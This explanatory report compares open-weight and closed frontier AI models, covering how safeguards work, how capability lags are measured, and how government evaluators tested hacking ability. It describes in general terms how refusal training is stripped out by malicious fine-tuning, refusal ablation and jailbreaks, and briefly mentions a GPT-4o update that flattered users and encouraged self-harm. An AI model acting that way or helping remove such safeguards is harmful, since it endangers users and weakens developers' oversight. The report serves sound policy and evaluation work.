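# Comparing the safety of open-weight and closed frontier AI models

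## Open-weight and closed models, and what a safety comparison can measure

AI developers release their most capable models, called frontier models, in two main ways. They publish the weights of an *open-weight* model as files that anyone can download, run and modify. They keep the weights of a *closed* model and sell access through an app, a website or a programming interface that they control. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether open release is safe, and evaluators test the two kinds of model side by side to provide evidence. The tests measure several different things, and the model that does better on one measurement can do worse on another.

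### Weights and who holds them

A language model is, in effect, a very large formula that turns input text into output text, and its weights are the numbers in that formula. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the output is good. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who has the finished weights can copy them for almost nothing.

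Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model on their own machines, without sending data to the developer, and can pass copies on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, lists as a further attraction that no provider can change or retire a user's copy. Users can also alter the model, usually by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples they choose that adjusts the weights so the model behaves more like the examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and someone else might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing requests for malware.

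Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs), to releases that include the weights, training data and code. They class a model as closed unless its weights can be downloaded. This distinction is a little less clear when a company sells fine-tuning through its API, because customers can then change the model's behaviour without seeing the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that researchers have used this kind of fine-tuning to elicit harmful behaviour from models. However, the company still runs the service and can cut off a customer's access.

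An *open-weight* release provides less than an *open-source* one. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, so that others can reproduce the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The missing data hardly limits misuse, since the weights are enough to run and modify the model. Licence terms also offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

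Lambert's list of open-weight families includes Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi, and GLM from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). All of these developers except Meta are Chinese. The closed models usually compared with them are Anthropic's Claude (whose versions have names such as Opus, Sonnet and Mythos), OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. OpenAI also published the weights of a model called gpt-oss in August 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) placed Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, two of the newest open-weight models, 93 and 177 days behind the closed frontier, respectively, on 3 December 2026.

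A model can also move from one category to the other. In July 2026, Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 as a service on its own computers. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company planned to release the weights about ten days later. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Developers have good reason to pause before releasing weights, because afterwards they no longer decide who uses the model or for what.

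### What publication gives away

Safeguards against misuse can be in the model's weights (*model-level safeguards*) or in the system around the model (*system-level safeguards*). At the model level, the developer may train the model to refuse harmful requests, or filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. System-level safeguards include monitoring, account bans and, commonly, a classifier, which is a separate program that scans prompts and answers and blocks the harmful ones. A *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, can sometimes get past both kinds of safeguard.

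In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, UK AISI classifies safeguards more finely, with separate categories for access (who may use the system) and maintenance (how fast the developer repairs a weakness). It concludes that system-level, access and maintenance safeguards become largely infeasible once the weights are public.

| Protection | What the provider of a closed model can do | What becomes of it once the weights are public |
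|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Scan use for signs of misuse and keep logs | Copies run on private machines, out of the developer's sight |
| Classifiers | Block harmful prompts and answers | The developer can supply a filter with the weights, but the user can switch it off |
| Access control | Check identities, ban accounts, keep riskier functions for vetted customers | Anyone can obtain a copy, and there is no account to ban |
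| Patches | Fix a newly found weakness for all users at once | The developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to adopt it |
| Withdrawal | Take the model offline or go back to an earlier version | Ending downloads slows the spread; existing copies keep working |
| Refusal training | Keep it in place and update it | It comes with the download, and the user can train or edit it away |

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to illustrate withdrawal. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

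Refusal training is the only protection in the table that stays with the weights when they are downloaded. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to bypass it: prompts, changes to the weights, and changes to the model's internal state while it runs. Anyone who has the weights can use all three, but an ordinary customer of a closed model can use only prompts. One way to change the weights is refusal ablation, or "abliteration", which locates the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal and edits it out of the weights without any training.

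The contrast is less sharp than it looks in the table. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that filters released with open weights still help against accidents and unskilled users. The developer of an open-weight model can also run a hosted version with every protection in the middle column, though those protections don't apply to people who run the weights on their own hardware. A closed model stays closed only while its weights are secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

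### Four quantities

"Safer" can refer to any of four quantities: raw capability, behaviour as shipped, capability after someone has removed the safeguards, and marginal risk.

*Raw capability* is what a model can do when nothing restricts it. The *capability lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. It compares the models' raw capability and doesn't measure their safeguards. Evaluators can't determine capability by inspecting the weights, so they have to get the model to demonstrate it. This work is called *elicitation*, and it uses prompts, tools, repeated attempts, a larger computing budget and sometimes further training. For tasks with many steps, evaluators also need a *scaffold*, software that lets the model act as an agent by giving it tools, a memory and a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again.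 The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work to UK AISI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a standard scaffold, with a budget of half a million or a million weighted tokens (words or pieces of words) on several of its benchmarks. Too little elicitation produces a low score, so a measured capability is best treated as the minimum the model can do.

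Refusals also lower the score. Developers avoid this by testing a *helpful-only model*, a version they have trained to answer without refusing. Outside testers can use one only if the developer gives them access. CAISI tested the capabilities of closed American models with system-level safeguards off and model-level safeguards on. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports tests of closed models with system-level safeguards off. Scores from such tests may therefore still understate raw capability because of refusals.

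*Behaviour as shipped* is how a model behaves for an ordinary user, including its refusals and filters. To measure this, CAISI tested closed models with their system-level safeguards on, to match the public versions, and ran open-weight models on its own servers with no safeguards added, as a private user would. It did not test Z.ai's hosted service, where results might have differed. CAISI regards its refusal results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easy misuse is, because they cover only prompting, and a user with the weights can do more than that.

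Evaluators measure *capability after removal of the safeguards* by stripping out a model's refusals and then testing it again. One method is *malicious fine-tuning*, in which evaluators train the model further to estimate what a hostile user could get from it. The result may differ from the model's raw capability, since clumsy fine-tuning can damage a model and extra training can teach it new things. For an open-weight model, this is the measure that matters when an attacker is determined. Outsiders usually cannot measure it for a closed model.

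*Marginal risk* is the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. It depends on the model, but equally on what else people can download, who wants to do harm, and how good the defences are. Bengio and colleagues call the estimate complex and dependent on context, and a benchmark score cannot replace it.

The phrase *safety gap* has two uses. Dombrowski and colleagues use it for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it means the difference between the safeguards of open-weight models and those of closed ones. A model released without safeguards has a safety gap of zero under the first definition, because there is nothing to remove, but the largest possible gap under the second.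 From here on, the phrase has only Dombrowski and colleagues' meaning.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 harmful tasks; all the figures that follow are invented. A closed model is able to do 60% of them but complies with only 2% of requests. An open-weight model is able to do 40% and complies with every request. On raw capability the closed model leads by 20 percentage points. To estimate how much harmful help a user receives, multiply ability by compliance, which is how Dombrowski and colleagues estimate what they call effective dangerous capability:

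- Closed model: 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012, or 1.2%
- Open-weight model: 0.40 × 1.00 = 0.40, or 40%

The closed model helps with 12 tasks and the open-weight model with 400, about 33 times as many.

Multiplying compliance by ability assumes that the two are independent, so that the closed model is no more likely to comply with a task it can do than with one it cannot. Without that assumption, the closed model's figure could be anywhere from zero, if all 20 requests it complies with are beyond its ability, to 2%, if all are within it. The open-weight model's figure is 40% regardless, because it never refuses, so the ranking doesn't change. It could change if the numbers were closer. For a model with 60% ability and 50% compliance, the product is 30%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Dombrowski and colleagues face a related difficulty, since they measure compliance on dangerous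 open-ended questions and ability on harmless multiple-choice questions from the same fields. If a model is worse at the dangerous questions, the product overstates the danger.

Repeated attempts also change the calculation. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of compliance, a user who sent every request 50 times would get past the refusals on about 64% of tasks and receive help with about 38%, nearly level with the open-weight model. A model that refuses a request once tends to refuse it again, so simple repetition would probably achieve less than this, while a good jailbreak might achieve more. Monitoring and bans are useful here because a customer who asks for the same piece of malware 50 times is easy to notice.

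Suppose someone removes any safeguards from each model without changing its ability. The open-weight model delivers 40% before and after, so its safety gap is zero. If its developer had trained it to refuse 95% of requests, it would deliver 2% as shipped and 40% after removal, a safety gap of 38 points. The closed model's gap would be larger, at 58.8 points, but only the developer or someone who stole the weights could exploit it in full.

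Measuring marginal risk requires knowing how many of the tasks people could already do without either model. If they could already download another model that does 380 of the open-weight model's 400 tasks without refusing, the new release would add 20 tasks. If no such model existed, it would add up to 400, minus those a user could already do with a search engine and a textbook.

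## Capability lag in months: how indices compute it

Estimates from 2026 of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about two to ten months. Differences between the models explain only part of that range. To calculate the lag, an analyst combines each model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number, identifies the best closed model on each date, and then finds the date when the best closed model had the score that the best open-weight model has now. Each step involves a choice that can change the estimate by months.

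### From many scores to one scale

Averaging percentages from different benchmarks can be misleading, because ten points may be easy to gain on one benchmark and very hard on another. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, addressed this by setting each era's best result to 100, scoring the other models relative to it and averaging four benchmarks with equal weight. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9. An average like this ranks models from the same era, but it has no fixed scale for comparing eras, and it doesn't work when models were tested on different benchmarks.

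*Item response theory* (IRT) gets around both problems. It comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. From the pattern of right and wrong answers they estimate, at the same time, how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI (2026) used this approach to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It chose the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model, in which the probability that a model solves a task is

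p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing the task. Neither θ nor δ is known beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the observed successes and failures. CAISI's data covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

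The formula is easier to work with as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds come to e^(θ − δ), so when two models attempt the same task its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI converts θ into points, scaled so that every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. V4 Pro received 800 points and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 received 1260:

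- Difference: 1260 − 800 = 460 points
- Ratio of odds: 10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14
- On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%.

The same calculation predicts that GPT-5.5 would solve about 61% of tasks that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, and about 99% of tasks that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time. CAISI reports a margin of error of ±28 points for each score. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores is about 420 to 500 points, and the odds ratio is about 11 to 18.

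The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving a single task, and the factor is smaller across a whole benchmark. Suppose V4 Pro solves three tasks 1%, 50% and 99% of the time, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on each, GPT-5.5 would solve them about 12%, 93% and 100% of the time. Its average would be 69%, which is a little over twice V4 Pro's odds. In CAISI's actual results, GPT-5.5 has about five times V4 Pro's odds on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges (71% against 32%), and one and a half times on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix (81% against 74%). V4 Pro's shortfall seems to differ from field to field, and a formula with one θ per model cannot represent that.

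The weighting of fields therefore affects the result. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. Among the nine benchmarks in its table of results for V4 Pro, three mathematics contests together receive a fifth of the weight, as much as ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning. The full calculation includes seven other benchmarks, so the exact shares differ.

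Opinion on applying IRT to AI models is mixed. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for CAISI's parent institute, favour explicit statistical models of benchmark results, partly because these estimate each item's difficulty. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, caution that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the standard methods assume. An exam board may have thousands of unrelated candidates, whereas CAISI had 35 models, many of them successive versions from the same few companies.

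### From points to months

To convert a capability gap from points to months, CAISI plots each model's capability against its release date and draws straight trend lines through the leading models. According to its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI starts the lines at OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning. It fits them by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between each model's plotted capability and the line. The lag is the horizontal distance between two lines, which is how much earlier one line reached a given capability than the other.

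V4 Pro's lag was about eight months. A direct match gives the same figure, since CAISI found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. CAISI changed its tests between the two estimates, so the shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models gained two months on the frontier. The 15 benchmarks behind the GLM-5.2 figure don't include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79%. Dropping a test on which the trailing model did badly would shorten the measured lag even if no model had improved.

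CAISI's trend lines also compare countries rather than open-weight and closed models. A model counts as frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from the same country. An American open-weight model that set a record would go on the American line, and a closed Chinese model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, could go on the Chinese one. The gap between the lines is a reasonable proxy for the open–closed lag because the best American models are closed and most of the best Chinese ones are open-weight, but it can mislead in particular fields.

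Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time and an advance on earlier open-weight models, though only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 40.0% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, while OpenAI's older open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5%. Anyone tracking only Chinese models would therefore have underestimated the capabilities of models already available to download.

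The same evaluation shows that a model's lag can vary between subjects. Anthropic's Opus 4 was five and a half months older than Kimi K2 Thinking. The Kimi model scored higher on competition mathematics problems (84.3% to 66.7%) and graduate-level science questions (83.8% to 78.8%), but lower on SWE-Bench Verified (56.2% to 66.7%) and on CVE-Bench, another hacking test (50.5% to 66.7%). Measured against Opus 4, Kimi K2 Thinking was less than five and a half months behind in mathematics and more than that in software and hacking.

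### Epoch AI's index

The research institute Epoch AI compares open-weight with closed models directly. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. The formula resembles CAISI's but has an extra parameter:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of a whole benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) with a slope of 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points for WeirdML but only 13 for ARC-AGI. CAISI's one-parameter statistical model has no slope term, so it treats every task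 as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. It recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. A model also needs at least four benchmark scores in the informative range between 10% and 90%, so new releases can be late to enter the index.

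In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag by drawing one line for the best closed model at each date since January 2023 and another for the best open-weight model, then averaging the horizontal distance between them. This gave an average lag of 3.5 months, which Epoch rounded to three in its headline, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points. The lag varied a great deal over time, and for a while in 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model.

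Epoch AI's May 2026 update put the lag at four months and the gap at 8 points. This time, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It judged significance with the bootstrap, a technique that here meant resampling the benchmark scores at random many times and recalculating the index each time. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch counted it as having caught up.

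That rule is generous to open-weight models because it counts them as caught up once the data can no longer rule out that they equal the closed model. Noisier data would therefore shorten the measured lag. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to exceed the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. Epoch describes the four-month figure as slightly larger than its earlier one, but four months is well inside the October interval and the procedure had changed, so the two estimates are weak evidence that the lag grew.

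Even with exact scores, the lag depends on which closed model the analyst compares with the open-weight one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, had an ECI of 151.6 in Epoch's data. GPT-5, from August 2025, had 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had 153.5. Matching Kimi K2.6 with GPT-5 gives a lag of more than eight months, while matching it with Gemini 3 Pro gives five months. Closed models' scores rise in steps, and an open-weight model's score usually falls between two of those scores.

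### Clocks on single benchmarks

Another method doesn't use a common scale. The analyst sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time from when the first closed model crosses a threshold to when the first open-weight model does. Each of these intervals is one measurement of the lag.

Suppose that all models score below 45% until a closed model scores 48% in January. Another closed model scores 61% in May, and an open-weight model scores 52% in September. The lag is then eight months at the 45% threshold and four months at the 50% threshold. Four months have also passed since a closed model reached the 55% and 60% thresholds, but those lags don't count yet because no open-weight model has reached them.

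In 2026, this *threshold-clock method* gave a lag of roughly 8–10 months on eight private benchmarks, whose tasks are not publicly available, and 4–6 months on nine public ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

The method is easy to check by hand, but it needs a complete record. If nobody tested the first open-weight model that could have crossed a threshold, the measured lag is too long, so the analyst has to decide which measurements to discard. The first model to cross a threshold is also more likely than most to have scored well by luck, and closed models get more chances at this if testers run more of them. On private benchmarks, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores. These problems could account for part of the roughly four-month difference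 between the private and public results, but probably not all of it.

### Two months or eight

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the effect of benchmark choice within a single model. By DeepSeek's own figures it was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old. By CAISI's, it was eight months behind. CAISI didn't find that DeepSeek had misreported its results, and it reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The disagreement comes mostly from which tests each side counted. Both stories are visible in CAISI's own results:

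| Benchmark | Content | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench, non-public | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
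| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-style science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

V4 Pro is level with or ahead of Opus 4.6 on the last three rows, consistent with DeepSeek's figures, but trails it by 14 to 17 percentage points on the first three.

One possible reason is *contamination*, where benchmark questions or answers get into a model's training data and the model recalls solutions instead of working them out. Unpublished tasks are much harder to contaminate. A developer can also raise its scores without any leak by training on tasks that resemble a popular benchmark. The results on the two non-public tests in the table fit either explanation. CTF-Archive-Diamond fits less well, because it is public and V4 Pro still did badly on it. V4 Pro may simply be weaker at long tasks with tools and at unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions.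 Some of the exam-style benchmarks are also near their ceiling, and when every model scores above 90%, a better model can score only slightly higher.

*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market that would produce this pattern. The leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new training environments, which are simulated workplaces where models practise tasks and are graded automatically. The laboratories behind them, often Chinese, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. They can keep up on benchmarks that resemble these environments, but they do much worse on unusual tests such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2. Lambert presumes that Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but he rejects this as the explanation for their success and considers their models genuinely strong. He also cites a closed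 model, Google's Gemini 3, which had excellent benchmark results even though few people were using it for agents.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern two months after V4 Pro. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that it scored about 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% of the older Opus 4.6, although the two were within a few points of each other on SWE-Bench Verified. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists recent studies of single fields that also found lags longer than the four months on Epoch's general index: about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months on an index of cyber capability (October 2026).

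CAISI's figure also has weaknesses. CAISI built PortBench and had not yet described it in detail, so outsiders cannot rerun it and have to take one of V4 Pro's worst results on trust. Giving abstract reasoning a fifth of the weight is a judgement, and a different set of domains would give a different lag. CAISI's chart of V4 Pro's weaknesses includes only benchmarks on which the model trailed, so the shortfall looks more uniform than in the full table. A sceptic might add that CAISI, as a US government body, has an interest in a result that puts American models well ahead.

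CAISI states that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't select any based on results. This is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, and DeepSeek, which chose what to report, made no equivalent commitment. It doesn't settle whether the benchmarks were good ones. CAISI also gave models the same token budgets and scaffolds, although equal effort doesn't necessarily get the best out of each model. For misuse, the longer lags are probably the better guide, since someone planning harm is unlikely to need the answer to a well-known exam question.

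### Which date counts

A lag is the difference between two dates, and both can be disputed. On 23 October 2026, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had begun to offer the model through its API that day and had promised the weights by 4 November. Raschka matched the model with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. The lag was therefore 52 days when the API opened, 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days by 3 December.

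The right date for a question about open release is when the weights came out, because until then Moonshot could still monitor and refuse users. Databases don't always make that date easy to use. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page listed the model as proprietary, which was correct at the time. An analyst who downloaded the data then and sorted it by label would have counted the best forthcoming open-weight model as closed.

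The rise from 64 to 93 days happened without any change in the models. A lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so a model's lag is lowest on launch day. If new open-weight leaders appear every three months and are each two months behind at launch, the lag climbs from two months to five before it drops again, and it averages three and a half. This is one reason Epoch's average over many days can be longer than the lags people quote at a launch. Launch-day lags also vary widely. Raschka's figures include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

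For closed models, people compiling an index often have to choose between the announcement date and the release date. Epoch AI lists 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as the date of the version that customers could use. That 117-day gap is nearly as long as the average lag in Epoch's May estimate. The better date depends on whether someone wants to know when the capability first existed or when the public could use it.

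Some closed models have no public release date because the developer keeps them for its own use or offers them only to selected customers. Even for a model that is released, the lag depends on which date is used. A developer might finish a closed model in March, share it with a few partners in April and sell it to everyone in June. If an equally capable open-weight model appears in December, the lag is nine, eight or six months. CAISI's chart for V4 Pro covers publicly released models and Raschka uses publicly available ones, so their lags correspond to the six months in this example. Epoch lists unreleased models and weak results on private benchmarks as reasons its estimate may be too low.

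### When the frontier jumps

The gap in points and the lag in months can change independently. When CAISI tested V4 Pro, the model was 199 points behind Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 460 points behind GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. GPT-5.5's release widened the gap by 261 points but did not change the lag, because the date when closed models first reached V4 Pro's level was still August 2025.

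A gap in points does not convert to months at a fixed rate. If GPT-5 stood at about 800 points, then the American models in CAISI's table gained about 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6 and 261 in the eleven weeks after it. A 460-point gap equals about fourteen months at the slower pace and four and a half at the faster one. The conversion rate also varies in Raschka's comparison, which uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. On 3 December the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 and Ergo had 323. Ergo's gap to the leader was about one and a half times as large as Kimi's in points and almost twice as large in days.

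All the lags so far are backward-looking, measuring how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now. People who plan defences want to know how long it will be until anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed one. UK AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time for defenders, which is a forward-looking use. The two lags are equal if both kinds of model improve at the same steady rate. After a sudden jump at the closed frontier, such as the one UK AISI observed in hacking ability in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the backward-looking lag stays the same, but the forward-looking lag may be much longer.

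A forward-looking lag can be measured only once it ends. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Those 130 days were both the forward-looking lag from o1-preview, which nobody could have measured in September, and the backward-looking lag of the best open-weight model in January. For a lag that has not ended, the time elapsed so far gives only a minimum.

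Some analysts extend the past trend instead. Dborin used the backward-looking lag on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index to predict the date in the title of *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. On that date, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on the Progress Index. The forecast had been closer on the Intelligence Index. In October, Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 points on it, ahead of Fable 5.1 and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

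## Head-to-head tests of hacking ability

Evaluators have published more direct comparisons of open-weight and closed models for hacking than for any other dangerous skill. Hacking suits direct testing because a computer can check whether an attack worked, and evaluators can build a target that nobody else relies on. They give each model similar targets, tools and budgets, then measure how long after a closed model an open-weight model with similar results was released. In most of the 2026 tests, open-weight models lagged by four to seven months.

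### Short tasks and a simulated network

UK AISI published its first comparison of this kind in July 2026. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, each a candidate for the best open-weight hacking model when it was released.

One part of the study used short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out how software works from its compiled form (reverse engineering), attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. UK AISI chose 70 of the 96 tasks in its collection so that it could compare the results with those of older models. It grades tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security training, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5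 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This was true at all four levels of difficulty, although eight expert tasks are too few to show a small difference. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When UK AISI repeated the exercise with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model again did about as well as the same closed models.

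The other part of the study used simulated company networks, which UK AISI calls cyber ranges. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines on four connected subnetworks. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the best closed model at hacking, so V4 Pro lagged by more than seven months.

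GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. Small differences in reliability can have large effects over a long attack. A model with a 99% chance of getting through each of 32 steps would finish about 72% of the time, while one with a 95% chance would finish about 19% of the time. GLM-5.2's runs don't fit this pattern of gradual losses. UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a technique that the next step required or had trouble sustaining a long plan. The cause matters for misuse because a skilled person could help a model past one hard step much more easily than supervise it for the whole attack.

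UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than short tasks, though its other networks gave broadly similar results. None of the networks had active defenders or security software, and the tests didn't penalise models for setting off alerts. These omissions make the tests easier for every model, so they probably affect predictions about real attacks more than they affect the measured lag between open and closed models.

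UK AISI's internal tests had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The drop to 4 to 7 months suggests that open-weight models were catching up, but the newer range comes from comparing only two such models with closed models from February 2026 or earlier. It therefore excludes the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. UK AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those advances.

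### Exploits and what an average leaves out

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month with different tasks and reached a similar conclusion. When it applied item response theory to hacking benchmarks alone, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. That lag is shorter than the six months on CAISI's overall index. Compared with newer closed models, GLM-5.2 was well behind, as CAISI's scores on two of these benchmarks show:

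| Model | CTF-Archive-Diamond | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 21.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% |

The closed models rank in a different order on the two tests. GPT-5.5 leads on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, while Mythos Preview leads by more than 16 points on ExploitBench.

An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something it shouldn't. ExploitBench, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen flags mark its progress, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, through reading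 and writing memory at will, to *arbitrary code execution*, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The score is the percentage of available flags captured across all 41 flaws.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly ran this test on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, before the company had released the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The assessment doesn't name those models, so outsiders can't tell from the gap in scores how many months behind Kimi K3 is.

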